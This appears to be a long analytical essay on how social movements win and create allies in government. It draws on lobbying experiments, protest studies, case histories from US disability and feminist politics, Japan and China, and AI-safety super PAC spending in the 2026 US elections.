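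Karol and Thurston suggest several reasons why a legislator's personal background matters more when an issue is new. Legislators and their staff don't know what voters think and may assume that voters agree with them. They may listen most to their own religious or ethnic community. Few organized groups will punish them for a wrong vote. One can add that a legislator with no record on an issue can't be accused of inconsistency.

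Advocates can look for support in both parties and appeal to whatever each legislator already cares about. Hall and Deardorff's reasoning implies that weak preferences are the easiest to change. But a legislator who barely cares about an issue will probably not work hard on it, so a movement may win her vote and still need another legislator to push the issue.

Allies won this way may not stay allies. In the 1970s, feminists became tied to the Democrats and conservative Christians to the Republicans, and both sides organized to influence legislators. In April 1978, one abortion rights group mailed its supporters sample letters and told them that "numbers count." Karol and Thurston measured the gap between the parties on a scale where 1 means every Republican always voted for abortion restrictions and every Democrat always voted against them. Between 1977–78 and 1981–82, the gap grew from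 0.33 to 0.81. Among the roughly 30 members who served throughout, it grew from 0.13 to 0.52, so a large part of the change came from sitting legislators.

Karol and Thurston argue that politicians led voters on abortion. In 1967, Democrats in the California Assembly already supported abortion rights more than their Republican colleagues did, even though Republican voters were slightly more supportive than Democratic ones. The order of later events is less clear. California's Republican voters had become the more anti-abortion group by 1979, and the largest recorded jump in the Assembly came after that. Voters and activists may both have pushed legislators to change.

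A new issue can also be very difficult. Abzug thought gay rights was a dangerous subject, so she did not seek cosponsors for her bill in 1974. Karol suggests that conversion had a larger share in the early growth of support because the issue was then new. But dividing his figures by the number of years shows that conversion was no faster in that period, adding about 1.3 points a year in the House before 1993 and 1.5 afterward, and 1.2 and then 1.8 in the Senate. The later bill was narrower, which may have made it easier to support. Still, the absence of strong opposing pressure probably helps a movement more than novelty does.

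### Messages from constituents

Histories of abortion and gay rights can show that politicians changed their positions, but not what effect a particular letter or meeting had. To test such effects, some researchers have randomly chosen which officials advocates contact.

In an early experiment of this kind, run by Daniel Bergan and published in 2009, a grassroots campaign emailed a random group of New Hampshire state legislators about a pending bill. *Writing Your Representatives*, an essay that argues for contacting legislators, reports that the emails raised support for the bill by about 20 percentage points. Bergan wrote, in a passage reprinted in Better Democracy NZ's *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009), that phone calls might be more effective, since legislators say in polls that they pay more attention to calls and visits than to emails.

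Bergan and Cole (2015), in *Call Your Legislator*, randomly assigned Michigan state legislators either to a control group or to receive phone calls from constituents who supported a specific bill. According to *Writing Your Representatives*, the experiment tested 22, 33 and 65 calls. Bergan (2015), in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*, reports that the calls made legislators 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill, regardless of their party, their sex or how competitive their district was.

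Phone calls thus had a smaller effect than emails, contrary to Bergan's expectation. But the bills and states were different, and both estimates are imprecise. Michigan has only 148 state legislators, so if half of them received calls, the standard error of a simple comparison could be as large as 8 points, though researchers can reduce it by accounting for party and past votes. The true effect of the calls could be quite small, or much larger than 12 points.

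These results also may not apply to Congress. New Hampshire's lower house has 400 members, each with a few thousand constituents, so a member rarely gets even a handful of emails about one bill. A member of the US House represents about 760,000 people and hears from many more of them.

In an experiment published in 2011 as *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson gave legislators information about public opinion instead of asking constituents to contact them. According to the abstract, quoted in Washington Monthly, they surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals for a special session in the summer of 2008, then sent a random half of the legislature the results for their own districts. Those legislators were "much more likely" to vote the way their constituents wanted.

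This is encouraging for democracy, but it helps a movement only where the public shares the movement's views. If a proposal has 70% support in some districts and 30% in others, sending every legislator an accurate poll of their district could lose as many votes as it gains. A movement can send polls only to legislators whose districts support the proposal, but its opponents can send polls to the rest.

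Advocates also have a harder time meeting senior officials if they aren't known to be campaign donors. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2016) worked with a political group that sought meetings with 191 congressional offices about an environmental bill. All the prospective attendees had donated to political campaigns, but the group revealed this to only a random selection of offices. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew the attendees were donors. In a brief for the Scholars Strategy Network, Kalla and Broockman add that most of the attendees were small donors, so a movement may not need rich supporters to get the same advantage.

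The outcome in that experiment was a meeting, not a vote. If Hall and Deardorff are right, a meeting with an ally is valuable because the group can offer help, but a meeting with any other official may achieve very little.

### Four failures to persuade

*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) tested whether lobbyists can win legislators' public support by giving them facts about pending bills. It reports four experiments with real lobbyists in two state legislatures.

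| Experiment | Legislators | What the treated group received | Measure of support | Treated | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern state, 2016 | 81 | Face-to-face briefings from a disabled veteran on veterans' bills | Cosponsoring the bill | 13.5% | 16.3% |
| Northern state, 2016 | 210 | A research sheet, emailed twice by a college's lobbyist | Tweeting support | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Northern state, 2017 | 206 | A research sheet from the same lobbyist, by email and post | Tweeting support | 2.4% | 3.4% |
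| Northern state, 2018 | 196 | An email from the president of an association of colleges | Tweeting support | 0% | 0% |

None of the lobbyists had a detectable effect, and legislators who received the research sheet in both 2016 and 2017 were no more supportive than those who never received it.

The experiments in the northern state are weaker evidence than their size suggests. In 2016 and 2017, the control group also received an email asking for a tweet, so Camp and colleagues tested whether research adds anything to a request, not whether lobbying works. Very few legislators tweeted. The 2016 percentages represent three expressions of support in the treated group and six in the control group. In 2018 nobody in either group tweeted, which is better evidence about the request than about legislators' views of the policy.

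The southern experiment is a better test. The veteran knew the legislature well, met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him, and discussed bills on which nobody else was lobbying. Despite this access, his briefings had no measurable effect on cosponsorship. After adjusting for differences between bills, Camp and colleagues estimated a change of −1.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.1. A gain of about 3 points is still plausible, but a gain of 12 is very unlikely.

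A member of the legislature's own staff gave the same information to other legislators, who cosponsored 26.7% of the bills. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust such information more when it comes from nonpartisan staff. They may be right, but most of the apparent effect arose because the staff member happened to be assigned some popular bills. After adjusting for this, the effect is 4.0 points with a standard error of 3.1, so it could easily be due to chance. Better evidence comes from an experiment the previous year, in which Zelizer found that briefings by the same staff member raised cosponsorship by about 5 points.

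### What could reconcile the experiments

The simplest explanation is that legislators respond to voters more than to lobbyists. From the emails and calls in New Hampshire and Michigan, and the poll in New Mexico, legislators learned something about the people who could reelect them, while the briefings covered the merits of a policy. Camp and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan that compared calls from an interest group's staff with calls from constituents. The staff's calls made state legislators no more likely to support the group's bill, but there was some evidence that constituents' calls increased support.

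The outcomes also differ. A legislator has to vote yes, vote no or visibly avoid voting, so a small push can matter if she is undecided, but she can ignore a request to tweet without consequence. This can't be the whole explanation, because Camp and colleagues also cite an experiment by Grose and co-authors in which lobbying raised legislators' public support on social media by 12 points. The lobbying worked when lobbyists took legislative staff to dinner, but not when they met in the capitol.

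Lobbyists may also achieve the most with people these experiments left out. In 2016, the college's lobbyist insisted on contacting party leaders, so Camp and colleagues could not assign them at random. In 2018, they excluded legislators with leadership posts or important committee positions. These are the allies Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to help most. The lobbyists also made contact when the bills were largely finished, too late to help an ally write one. The null results are therefore a reason to doubt that briefing many legislators persuades them, but they hardly test whether lobbying works by helping allies.

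Finally, the larger effects may be partly due to chance. Legislatures are small, so an experiment will often miss a modest effect, and the effects it does detect will tend to be overestimated. Camp and colleagues point out that party leaders, donors, journalists, lobbyists and constituents can't all have large, independent effects on the same legislators. If each could move support by 12 points, legislators' positions would change far more than they do.

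Even if the 12-point estimate is right, a campaign that arranges calls to 25 undecided legislators would gain only about three votes (25 × 0.12). That could decide a close vote but wouldn't be enough to pass a bill that is 20 votes short.

### Protest as a message to officials

Officials may treat a protest, like a flood of phone calls, as a sign of what some voters want and how much they care. In *Demonstrating Power*, Ruud Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave (2017) tested which features of a protest influence officials. They showed Belgian national and regional politicians television news reports of a demonstration and varied the reports at random.

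The features came from the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that protesters gain influence by displaying worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Worthy protesters behave respectably, united ones agree on what they want, and committed ones show that they will persist or make sacrifices. Politicians who saw a more impressive protest considered the issue more important, moved closer to the protesters' position and were more willing to act. Numbers and unity mattered most. Politicians' existing views strongly influenced their answers, but Wouters and Walgrave found no sign that those views changed how much a protest affected them.

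This experiment covers belief, position and intended effort together, and it separates a protest's effect from that of the public opinion behind it. But a movement can't choose its size as an experimenter can. It may also have to choose between size and unity, since a broad coalition draws a bigger crowd by including people who want different things.

The politicians were describing their reactions, which is much easier than acting on them. They answered soon after watching a single report, without pressure from a party leader or a competing report about an opposing group. Unlike saying they would raise an issue in parliament, actually raising it would take time from something else. A vote is also public, often comes months later, and may be on a bill that gives the protesters only part of what they want.

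The evidence from real votes and statements is more mixed. After the peace protests that Giugni studied, officials made friendlier statements, but there was no detectable change in spending. The Tea Party rallies did shift incumbents' votes slightly, but the incumbents may have been responding to the organizations that grew out of the rallies, which, unlike a crowd on television, could threaten their seats.

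## When do officials create the movement instead?

Officials sometimes ask for protest as well as respond to it. In the spring of 1976, a group of US civil servants wanted their department to issue rules against disability discrimination, but the head of the department was stalling. The civil servants encouraged disabled activists to demonstrate against him. A researcher who compared the dates of the demonstrations and the rules would see that protest came before policy, but would miss that officials had helped start the protest.

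One of the three explanations for why strong movements and friendly officials appear together is that the officials encourage the movement. An official may take up a cause before anyone has organized around it, which gives people a law to defend. She may also offer activists money or a place to meet, or ask those she knows for help. When a government itself funds or organizes activism, scholars call it state-sponsored mobilization. More often, a few officials act together, sometimes against the wishes of their superiors.

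### Placement or sponsorship?

Abers and Tatagiba use "institutional activism" for the work of people who take government jobs to advance a movement's agenda, which is also the hope behind fellowships that place AI policy staff. In *Politics of Empowerment*, the sociologist Pettinicchio uses the term more broadly, for people with access to power who champion causes that may overlap with a movement's. Someone could fit his definition without having met an activist, so evidence that institutional activists changed a policy doesn't show that a movement put them in a position to do so.

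The order of events can help to tell these cases apart:

| How the official became an ally | Typical order of events |
|---|---|
| Placement | She joins the movement, takes a government job, and then works for the cause there |
| Conversion | She takes a government job, the movement wins her over, and then she works for the cause |
| Official first | She takes a government job and works for the cause, and then people organize around it |

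To tell whether an official helped create a movement or the movement won her over, researchers need to know when she took up the cause and who was already working on it, as well as when she was hired. A woman who entered government in 1955 and joined a feminist group in 1966 was in office before the group existed, but the group may still have made her an ally. Researchers also have to decide when the movement began, which can change the answer.

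### Disability rights in the United States

From the 1920s, a small network of legislators, federal officials and charities ran US disability policy. They treated disabled people mainly as clients who needed services such as job training. In the late 1960s, some members of Congress and their staff began to treat access to buildings, transport and jobs as a right. Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 banned discrimination against disabled people in programs that receive federal money.

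In *From the Government to the Streets*, Pettinicchio (2012) studied this change using records of 1,275 congressional hearings, more than 300 laws, more than 800 nonprofit organizations, and protests reported in four newspapers. He concludes that Congress acted with little pressure from a movement or voters. The established disability groups were not asking for civil rights, pollsters rarely asked about disability, and the main wave of protest came after the act. One Senate aide recalled that the committee's staff had come up with Section 504 largely on their own.

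Some of these officials had personal reasons to care. Senator Bob Dole, for example, had a disability. Others saw an opportunity for their careers. Representative Mario Biaggi, who tried to stop federal money from going to inaccessible buses, had been looking for an issue to champion, according to his assistant. The cause also had few direct opponents. President Nixon vetoed the Rehabilitation Act twice, but he objected to the cost of its services, not to Section 504.

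The law had little force until the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare wrote rules for applying it. Staff at the department's Office for Civil Rights were so keen to do this that they helped draft the presidential order assigning the work. They finished a first draft of the rules in April 1975 without consulting disability groups. The department's secretary then asked for a study of the rules' effect on inflation, and the process stalled. Pettinicchio reports that two officials in charge, John Wodatch and Martin Gerry, encouraged demonstrations at the department's offices. The next secretary, Joseph Califano, also delayed. He approved the rules on April 28, 1977, after activists held sit-ins, according to the Zinn Education Project.

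Outside pressure did little to produce Section 504 but helped make it enforceable, since people could now sue under the new rules. In this case the movement was the mediator, and officials used it to prevail over their own superiors.

The government also supplied meeting places and money. President Truman set up a committee on the employment of disabled people in 1947, and activists at its 1973 meeting discussed forming a united national organization. Federal grants later paid a legal center to teach disabled people about their rights under Section 504. This funding didn't prevent the center from opposing the government later. It became the Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund, which fought the Reagan administration's attempts to narrow those rights in the 1980s.

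Officials may have done less on their own than this account suggests. Activists had founded the protest group Disabled in Action in 1971, and some protested against Nixon's second veto in 1973, before the act became law. The National Paraplegia Foundation had testified at hearings about access to Washington's subway. Newspapers also miss small protests. When disabled activists occupied a federal building in Atlanta shortly before Congress passed the Americans with Disabilities Act in 1990, the *Washington Post* did not mention it. The aides who remember writing Section 504 also naturally tend to emphasize their own part, and one of them compared Senate staffers to Martin Luther King.

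Lawmakers who had worked on civil rights for Black Americans saw a parallel with disabled people, and the office that encouraged the sit-ins had been enforcing civil rights law. So although the disability movement did not create these allies, the civil rights movement probably helped to.

By the time of the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, some activists from the movement that officials had encouraged in the 1970s had become officials themselves. Lex Frieden, for example, was secretary of a national coalition of disabled activists in 1974. Ten years later he was executive director of the federal council that drafted the first version of the act.

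### Feminists in and around government

The women's movement has a similar history, except that many of its insiders were committed activists. From the Second World War on, a few women reached senior posts in the federal bureaucracy. Bereni explains that they got to know one another through women's associations, many of them professional, and through Kennedy's commission on the status of women. Their information and contacts helped the National Organization for Women (NOW), founded in 1966, in its early years. They also quietly started some of the first sex discrimination cases before the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission.

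If the movement began with NOW, its insiders came first. But these women met through associations that dated from an earlier wave of feminism, in the first half of the century, so one generation of the movement helped to create the insiders who then helped to create the next. However, *Moving Feminist Activists Inside the American State* (2012) links the growing number of feminists in the bureaucracy to changes in women's education and employment, which is a reason not to credit the movement with every feminist in a government job.

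The political scientist Jo Freeman, reviewing Banaszak's book, describes what insiders could do that demonstrators could not. Insiders could not represent a plaintiff in court, but they could spot a promising case, refer the plaintiff and write the legal briefs. Some arranged for decision-makers to hear feminist views while keeping their own views private. Some even arranged protests against their own agencies.

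Freeman thinks outside pressure was essential to the many laws that helped women in the early 1970s. Once the movement had created a visible demand, insiders used their positions to write laws and the regulations that put them into effect. The two groups complemented each other because each could do something the other couldn't.

The interviews behind this account are better evidence of what active insiders did than of how common they were. Banaszak found her forty interviewees partly by asking participants to suggest others, which tends to lead to people who stayed in touch with the movement. Feminists who entered government and then did nothing for the cause would be harder to find this way.

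Statistical studies can compare insiders with outside groups more systematically, but they may not show where the insiders came from. *Social-Movement Insiders*, which attributed affirmative action to outside organizations and comparable worth to insiders, has this limitation. Comparable worth was already a goal of the women's movement, so the insiders did not invent the cause. Women's organizations might also have helped some of them get their jobs. If so, a regression that includes both groups could attribute to the insiders work that the organizations had started.

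One possible reason for the difference between the two policies is that comparable worth requires someone to compare the pay of, say, nurses and electricians across a whole workforce. State employees who understand the pay system may be more useful for this than a large demonstration. If so, a movement needs insiders more when its demands are technical.

### Pollution in Japan

In Japan, the people harmed by pollution acted first. By 1959, twelve years before the country had a national environment agency, fishermen were protesting against the chemical factory that had poisoned Minamata Bay with mercury. Minamata became one of four famous pollution cases. *The Organizational Demography of Japanese Environmentalism* (2016) cites estimates that by the start of the 1970s, at least 60% of Japan's citizens' movement organizations worked on ecological issues, mostly pollution.

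*The Formation of State Actor-Social Movement Coalitions and Favorable Policy Outcomes* (Stearns and Almeida, 2004) covers the period from 1956 to 1976 and attributes the movement's policy gains to several loose coalitions with state agencies, opposition parties, local governments and the courts. These partners could help in different ways. An opposition party could campaign against the government over pollution, while a court could order a company to pay its victims, but only after someone had sued.

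Officials thus did much to change policy, but they did not start the movement. Disruption was still necessary even with their help. In *Political Opportunities and Local Grassroots Environmental Movements*, an earlier study of the Minamata victims, Almeida and Stearns (1998) found that the victims' success depended on their ability to use disruptive tactics and varied with the political environment.

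This case fits the political mediation model well, since victims organized, found officials with reasons to help, and won more when conditions were favorable. It is weaker evidence that the movement created its allies, because a coalition can form when activists persuade an official, when the official approaches them, or when both already want the same thing.

### A phone call about the Nu River

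In August 2003, China's main economic planning agency held a meeting in Beijing to review a plan for thirteen dams on the Nu River, in the southwest. Zhou (2013), in *Making Sense of 'Semi Civil Society'*, reports that the only panel member to object was Mu Guangfeng, an official at the State Environmental Protection Administration, who said the project needed an environmental assessment. The planning agency approved it anyway. A law requiring such assessments was due to take effect on September 1, and Mu thought the dams' supporters were rushing to get approval before then.

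Mu then phoned an old friend, Wang Yongchen, a journalist who had founded the environmental group Green Earth Volunteers. Wang contacted other reporters, and newspapers and television soon covered the dams. In early September, Mu's agency held its own meeting of 36 experts, most of whom opposed the plan. Wang had recruited a leading river scientist and invited journalists from more than ten news organizations. Other activists collected signatures, including 10,000 from students. In April 2004, Premier Wen Jiabao suspended the project. He mentioned public concern and the objections of "the environmental protection side."

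Matsuzawa (2020), in *State-Movement Alliances*, calls this the first state-led environmental alliance in China. On her account, officials worked with activists to build public support for the agency's own goal of enforcing environmental assessments. This gave the activists more influence over the dams. Existing friendships may have made cooperation feel less risky in an authoritarian country.

Mu started this campaign, but he didn't create the movement behind it. Sausmikat traces Chinese environmental protest back to opposition to the Three Gorges Dam in the late 1980s, and Wang had already helped stop a dam in Sichuan. It is also hard to say which side was using the other. One activist told Büsgen (*NGOs and the Search for Chinese Civil Society*, 2006) that his group never confronted the government directly but supported one department against another. Mu described himself as an official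 for eight hours a day and an activist for the rest.

Personal ties seem to have mattered a lot. Yu Xiaogang, who led an environmental group in the province where the dams were planned, tried to change local officials' minds and failed. He also tried to meet the minister who headed Mu's agency during the minister's visit to the area, but the minister changed his schedule.

The alliance was fragile because the agency's superiors could overrule it, and Mu lost his post and moved to a less important one. CECC's *Chinese Government Approves Controversial Dam Project in Southwest* (2005) reports that the planning agency had approved a revised plan with fewer dams by January 2005. That August, the environmental agency itself approved a revised assessment, and more than sixty groups had to petition for its publication. Even so, the delay proved valuable. Zhou writes that the project had still not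 resumed by May 2013.

### Why an official would want a movement

Several of these officials turned to activists after losing an argument inside the government. The civil rights office could not get its secretary to sign the disability rules, and Mu was outnumbered on the dam panel. An official who can get her way through ordinary channels has less reason to invite demonstrators, who may ask for more than she wants to give. This fits the political mediation model, in which support for a bureau's mission is one of the benefits a movement can offer.

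The disability case shows that movements don't always create their allies. It doesn't show how often officials come first, because scholars may be drawn to cases that reverse the usual story. Even in the disability case, the officials had learned from an earlier movement. A young movement may also find allies whom an older one helped to create, and those allies are neither pure luck nor the young movement's own achievement.

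These cases are stronger evidence against the idea that allies are a fixed part of the background, because they show that a movement can make an existing ally more effective without changing the ally's mind or job. Mu opposed the dams both before and after he phoned Wang, so a researcher who listed allies at the start would correctly include him. But his objection had failed when he made it alone, and it became much more powerful once journalists, scientists and petitioners took it up. He could not have called on them if Wang had not spent years building those connections.

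A movement with little power over elections could find out which officials are losing arguments inside their agencies, get to know them before a crisis, and have experts and reporters ready when one of them calls.

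## Did AI safety groups elect champions in the 2026 US elections?

AI safety advocates want to prevent advanced AI systems from causing severe harm. In the 2026 congressional elections, groups on their side spent $44.4 million, while groups seeking lighter regulation spent $27.9 million. *The AI factions* (Gage 2026) takes both figures from a tracker run by Transformer, a news site about AI. Several candidates who had already worked on AI laws won seats. But most of these winners were Democrats, and Democrats won almost everywhere that year, so they might have won without the money.

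The groups worked mainly through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate spending with them.

### Who paid

Leading the Future, a super PAC network, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state AI laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million. Gage reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. The network backs Democrats through a super PAC called Think Big and Republicans through one called American Mission.

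Public First formed in response and wants stronger rules. Its central organization is Public First Action, a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*, a profile on a site that tracks tech money in politics. Public First Action is tied to three super PACs: Public First PAC, which works with both parties; Jobs and Democracy PAC, which backs Democrats; and Defending Our Values, which backs Republicans.

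Most of Public First's money came from Anthropic, an AI company that competes with OpenAI. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) put Anthropic's donations at $20 million in July. Gage put them at $40 million in November, so Anthropic presumably gave more in between.

Two newer groups campaigned openly on AI. Curi (2026) reports in *AI safety money floods into political races* that Guardrails Alliance, which draws on tech workers and teachers' unions, had raised $11.7 million by mid-October. Tomorrow Together announced $4 million in spending that month. Its leaders include Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign.

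It is debatable whether this was a movement electing its allies. Amenta and colleagues don't count business lobbies as movements, and Anthropic sells AI systems and would have to follow any rules that Public First's candidates wrote. Critics suspect the company favors policies that would benefit it, and Leading the Future's supporters argue that regulation protects established firms from new competitors.

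Some of the money came from individuals with less to gain. Curi names researchers at OpenAI and at Redwood, an AI safety organization, among the donors, so some OpenAI researchers and the company's president were funding opposite sides. Guardrails Alliance fits the usual idea of a movement fairly well. Public First looks more like an alliance between a movement and a company. That alliance could break down if the movement asked for something that would badly hurt the company, such as a halt to building more powerful AI.

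### New York's 12th district

Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member, co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state measure on AI safety. In June 2026 he ran in the Democratic primary for a congressional seat covering part of Manhattan. Super PACs that favored AI safety spent $19 million to support him, and Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg 2026). Stan puts Public First's share of the $19 million at about $15 million. The rest probably came from allied groups, such as one funded by staff at AI companies and a trading firm.

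Bores came second. Micah Lasher, another state assemblymember, won with 39% of the vote, and Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, finished a distant third. Lasher had been the favorite, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg had put $10 million behind him. Bores might have done much worse without the $19 million, so the result doesn't show that the money was useless.

Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. On election night he told the AI companies that he would not take his cues from either of them, then pledged to pursue the same AI regulation as Bores. By October he had endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

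Replacing one candidate with another helps a movement only if the two would act differently. Suppose the $19 million raised Bores's chance of winning by 20 percentage points. If Bores, once elected, had a 90% chance of becoming a champion of AI safety in Congress and Lasher has a 60% chance, the money added an expected 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06 champions, at a cost of about $317 million per champion. If Lasher had opposed regulation and had only a 10% chance, it would have added an expected 0.16 champions, at about $119 million each.

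Bores and Lasher may differ more than their campaigns suggested. Bores had already helped write an AI law, while Lasher's pledge carried little political risk in a district where both leading candidates favored regulation. If Lasher votes for other people's AI bills but writes none, the movement will have gained an ally but not a champion.

Leading the Future also got little for its money, if its aim was to keep supporters of regulation out of that seat. But both sides may have cared less about the seat than about what other politicians would learn from the race.

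### San Francisco

Scott Wiener, a California state senator, wrote a bill in 2024 to regulate the most advanced AI systems. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The next year, Wiener led the successful effort to pass the first major state AI safety law. In November 2026 he won the congressional seat that Nancy Pelosi, a former speaker of the House, was giving up. His opponent conceded the day after the election, according to The Information's *California Sends AI Safety Lawmaker to Congress*.

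Public First gave $3 million in October to a super PAC backing Wiener. Hashim and Irwin call this "another" $3 million, so Public First's total support for him was larger.

Wiener's main rival, Connie Chan of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, is also a Democrat, so the national swing to the Democrats can't explain why he beat her. Outside money therefore had a better chance of mattering here than in most races, although Wiener's prominence and long record as a state senator could also explain his win.

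How much the movement gained depends partly on what Chan would have done, and her views on AI are harder to establish than Lasher's. The difference in votes may have been small, because a typical San Francisco Democrat would probably vote for many of the AI bills that Wiener supports. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) reports that *Newsweek* rated every member of Congress on AI from 1 for a skeptic to 5 for a booster. On the data centers that run AI systems, Democrats averaged 1.97 and Republicans 3.64.

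The larger difference is their experience. Wiener has drafted AI bills, negotiated over them with companies and governors, and passed one. Few new members of Congress could start writing a detailed AI bill in their first month.

Wiener's election did not create a champion, because he was working on AI legislation before Public First existed. At most, the group helped him move to a higher office. He had already shown in Sacramento that he could pass an AI law, but he will now be one of 435 House members, and the state senate has lost its leading author of AI bills.

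### The wider record

Both networks did very well in the primaries. By July, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won, one had lost, and two had elections still to come, according to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Lieu. Public First had supported candidates in 11 races, and all but Bores had won.

When two opposing groups both win about nine primaries in ten, their records reflect how they choose candidates more than how much influence they have. Leading the Future often chose candidates who were already likely to win. Fox News reported that the group would spend $1.5 million on three candidates in reliably Republican districts, two of whom President Trump had endorsed.

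The cryptocurrency industry's election record shows how misleading win rates can be. Its main super PAC network, Fairshake, backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. But White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t*, finds that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races where they were clear or likely favorites and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

Public First's Democratic super PAC spent about $1.6 million supporting Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who won her March primary narrowly enough that the money could have decided it. The group is more likely to have saved an ally here than in the races its candidates won easily. As in New York, though, the value of her win depends on what her challenger would have done about AI.

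The general election was harder for both networks. Gage reports that Public First's Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost, and names nine of its candidates:

| Party | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Manny Rutinel (Colorado), Brian Poindexter (Ohio), Bob Brooks (Pennsylvania), Scott Wiener (California) | None |
| Republicans | Pete Ricketts (Nebraska) | Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer (Texas), Rhett Marques (Alabama), Scott Singer (Florida) |

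Leading the Future spent the most in the general election on South Carolina's Senate race, where two of its super PACs put $4.8 million into supporting the Republican, Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline." The group also backed Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, who both lost. Fox News had described Flint's district as reliably Republican, so Leading the Future probably expected him to win easily.

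Public First and Leading the Future took opposite sides in at least two races, and Public First lost both. One was the New York primary. The other was in Florida, where Leading the Future backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, and Public First backed Singer.

Tomorrow Together won all six of its races, and all five candidates whom Guardrails Alliance opposed in the general election lost. Gage combines these into a record of 11 for 11. But Senator Jon Husted of Ohio is on both lists, so the groups had ten different targets.

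### Why the totals differ

Published figures for AI election spending vary widely, mostly because they cover different dates or different groups. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported in August that AI-focused committees had raised $107 million and spent $55.5 million on federal races. Its figures came from Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White. The committees had raised more than they spent because they were saving money for the autumn.

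| Date | What the total covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| June | AI super PACs on both sides (Rogelberg) | More than $50 million |
| August | AI-focused committees' spending on federal races (Arizona Capitol Times) | $55.5 million |
| October | Safety groups and individual donors only (Curi) | $48 million |
| November 3 | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate races (Stan) | $79 million |
| November 6 | AI-focused super PACs (Gage) | $72.3 million |

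The last two totals are only three days apart, but the later one is smaller. They come from different trackers, which don't count the same groups and payments. In South Carolina, for example, Gage found $3.2 million for Graham in Transformer's tracker but $4.8 million in press reports. White's figure for AI is consistent with her wider totals. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) attributes $250 million to the crypto and AI industries together and $170.5 million to crypto alone, which leaves about $79.5 million for AI.

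These totals exclude state elections, which drew more than $20 million in AI money, mostly from Meta and Google. The federal totals also predate the reports that super PACs had to file by December 3, so the final figures may be higher.

By either tracker's count, the AI groups spent modestly. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reports that Elon Musk alone contributed more than $400 million to the midterms.

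### Did the money change who won?

Democrats won both houses of Congress, gaining more than 40 House seats. They also gained at least seven Senate seats from Republicans and won a Senate race in Kansas for the first time since 1932, according to Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*.

A swing this large could by itself account for most of the safety groups' record. Predicting that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose would have been right for eight of Public First's nine named candidates. If Public First's support had been powerful, more of the Republicans it backed should have won.

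The national swing also makes Tomorrow Together's perfect record less surprising, because all six of its targets were Republicans. If each had an even chance of losing, all six would lose only 1.6% of the time, but that rises to 26% if the swing gave each an 80% chance of losing, and higher if the races tended to swing together.

Husted's defeat in Ohio is especially hard to credit to safety groups. The crypto industry spent $64 million to keep his opponent, Sherrod Brown, out of the Senate, and Brown won anyway. Tomorrow Together had announced $4 million for all its races combined. Its message may have helped, but Brown was already making the same argument himself, calling Husted "the face of data centers."

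The defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat whom Guardrails Alliance opposed, is more interesting because a swing to the Democrats doesn't explain it. But it is only one race, and an incumbent can lose for many local reasons.

Researchers could get a better estimate by comparing the size of the swing in different districts. If Democrats gained 9 points on average where Tomorrow Together advertised and 8 points in similar districts where it didn't, the advertising probably added about a point. This comparison would be misleading if the group had chosen districts where voters were already angriest about AI. The group could avoid that problem in 2028 by choosing at random among suitable districts.

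### What voters said about AI

Gage cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters rated AI and data centers as a major or crucial influence on their choice. This is weaker evidence that AI affected the result than it may seem. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, point out that more voters said the same about other issues, including corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran.

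By contrast, few people named AI when polls asked for a single issue. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites an October survey by *The New York Times* and Siena in which less than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centers as the most important issue in their vote. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3% chose AI as the country's most important problem.

These answers can all be true, because a voter could rate five issues as major factors but name only one as the most important. Someone who thinks a data center is raising her electricity bill might tell one pollster that data centers matter and another that the economy matters most. The exit poll combined AI with data centers, so it doesn't show how many voters were worried about losing control of advanced AI.

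Local votes give clearer evidence about data centers. Voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures across ten states, with almost 20 of the measures in Ohio. The one exception was in Harwood, North Dakota. Some measures banned data centers or paused their construction. Others set conditions, such as the financial and operating limits that voters in Perry, Ohio, placed on large data center companies that seek tax breaks.

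The measures were probably on the ballot where opponents were already organized, so they don't represent the whole country. Still, winning 40 of 41 is remarkable. The opponents also needed less help from sympathetic officials, because voters decided directly. Where the law allows such votes, a movement with public support has much less need to find allies in office.

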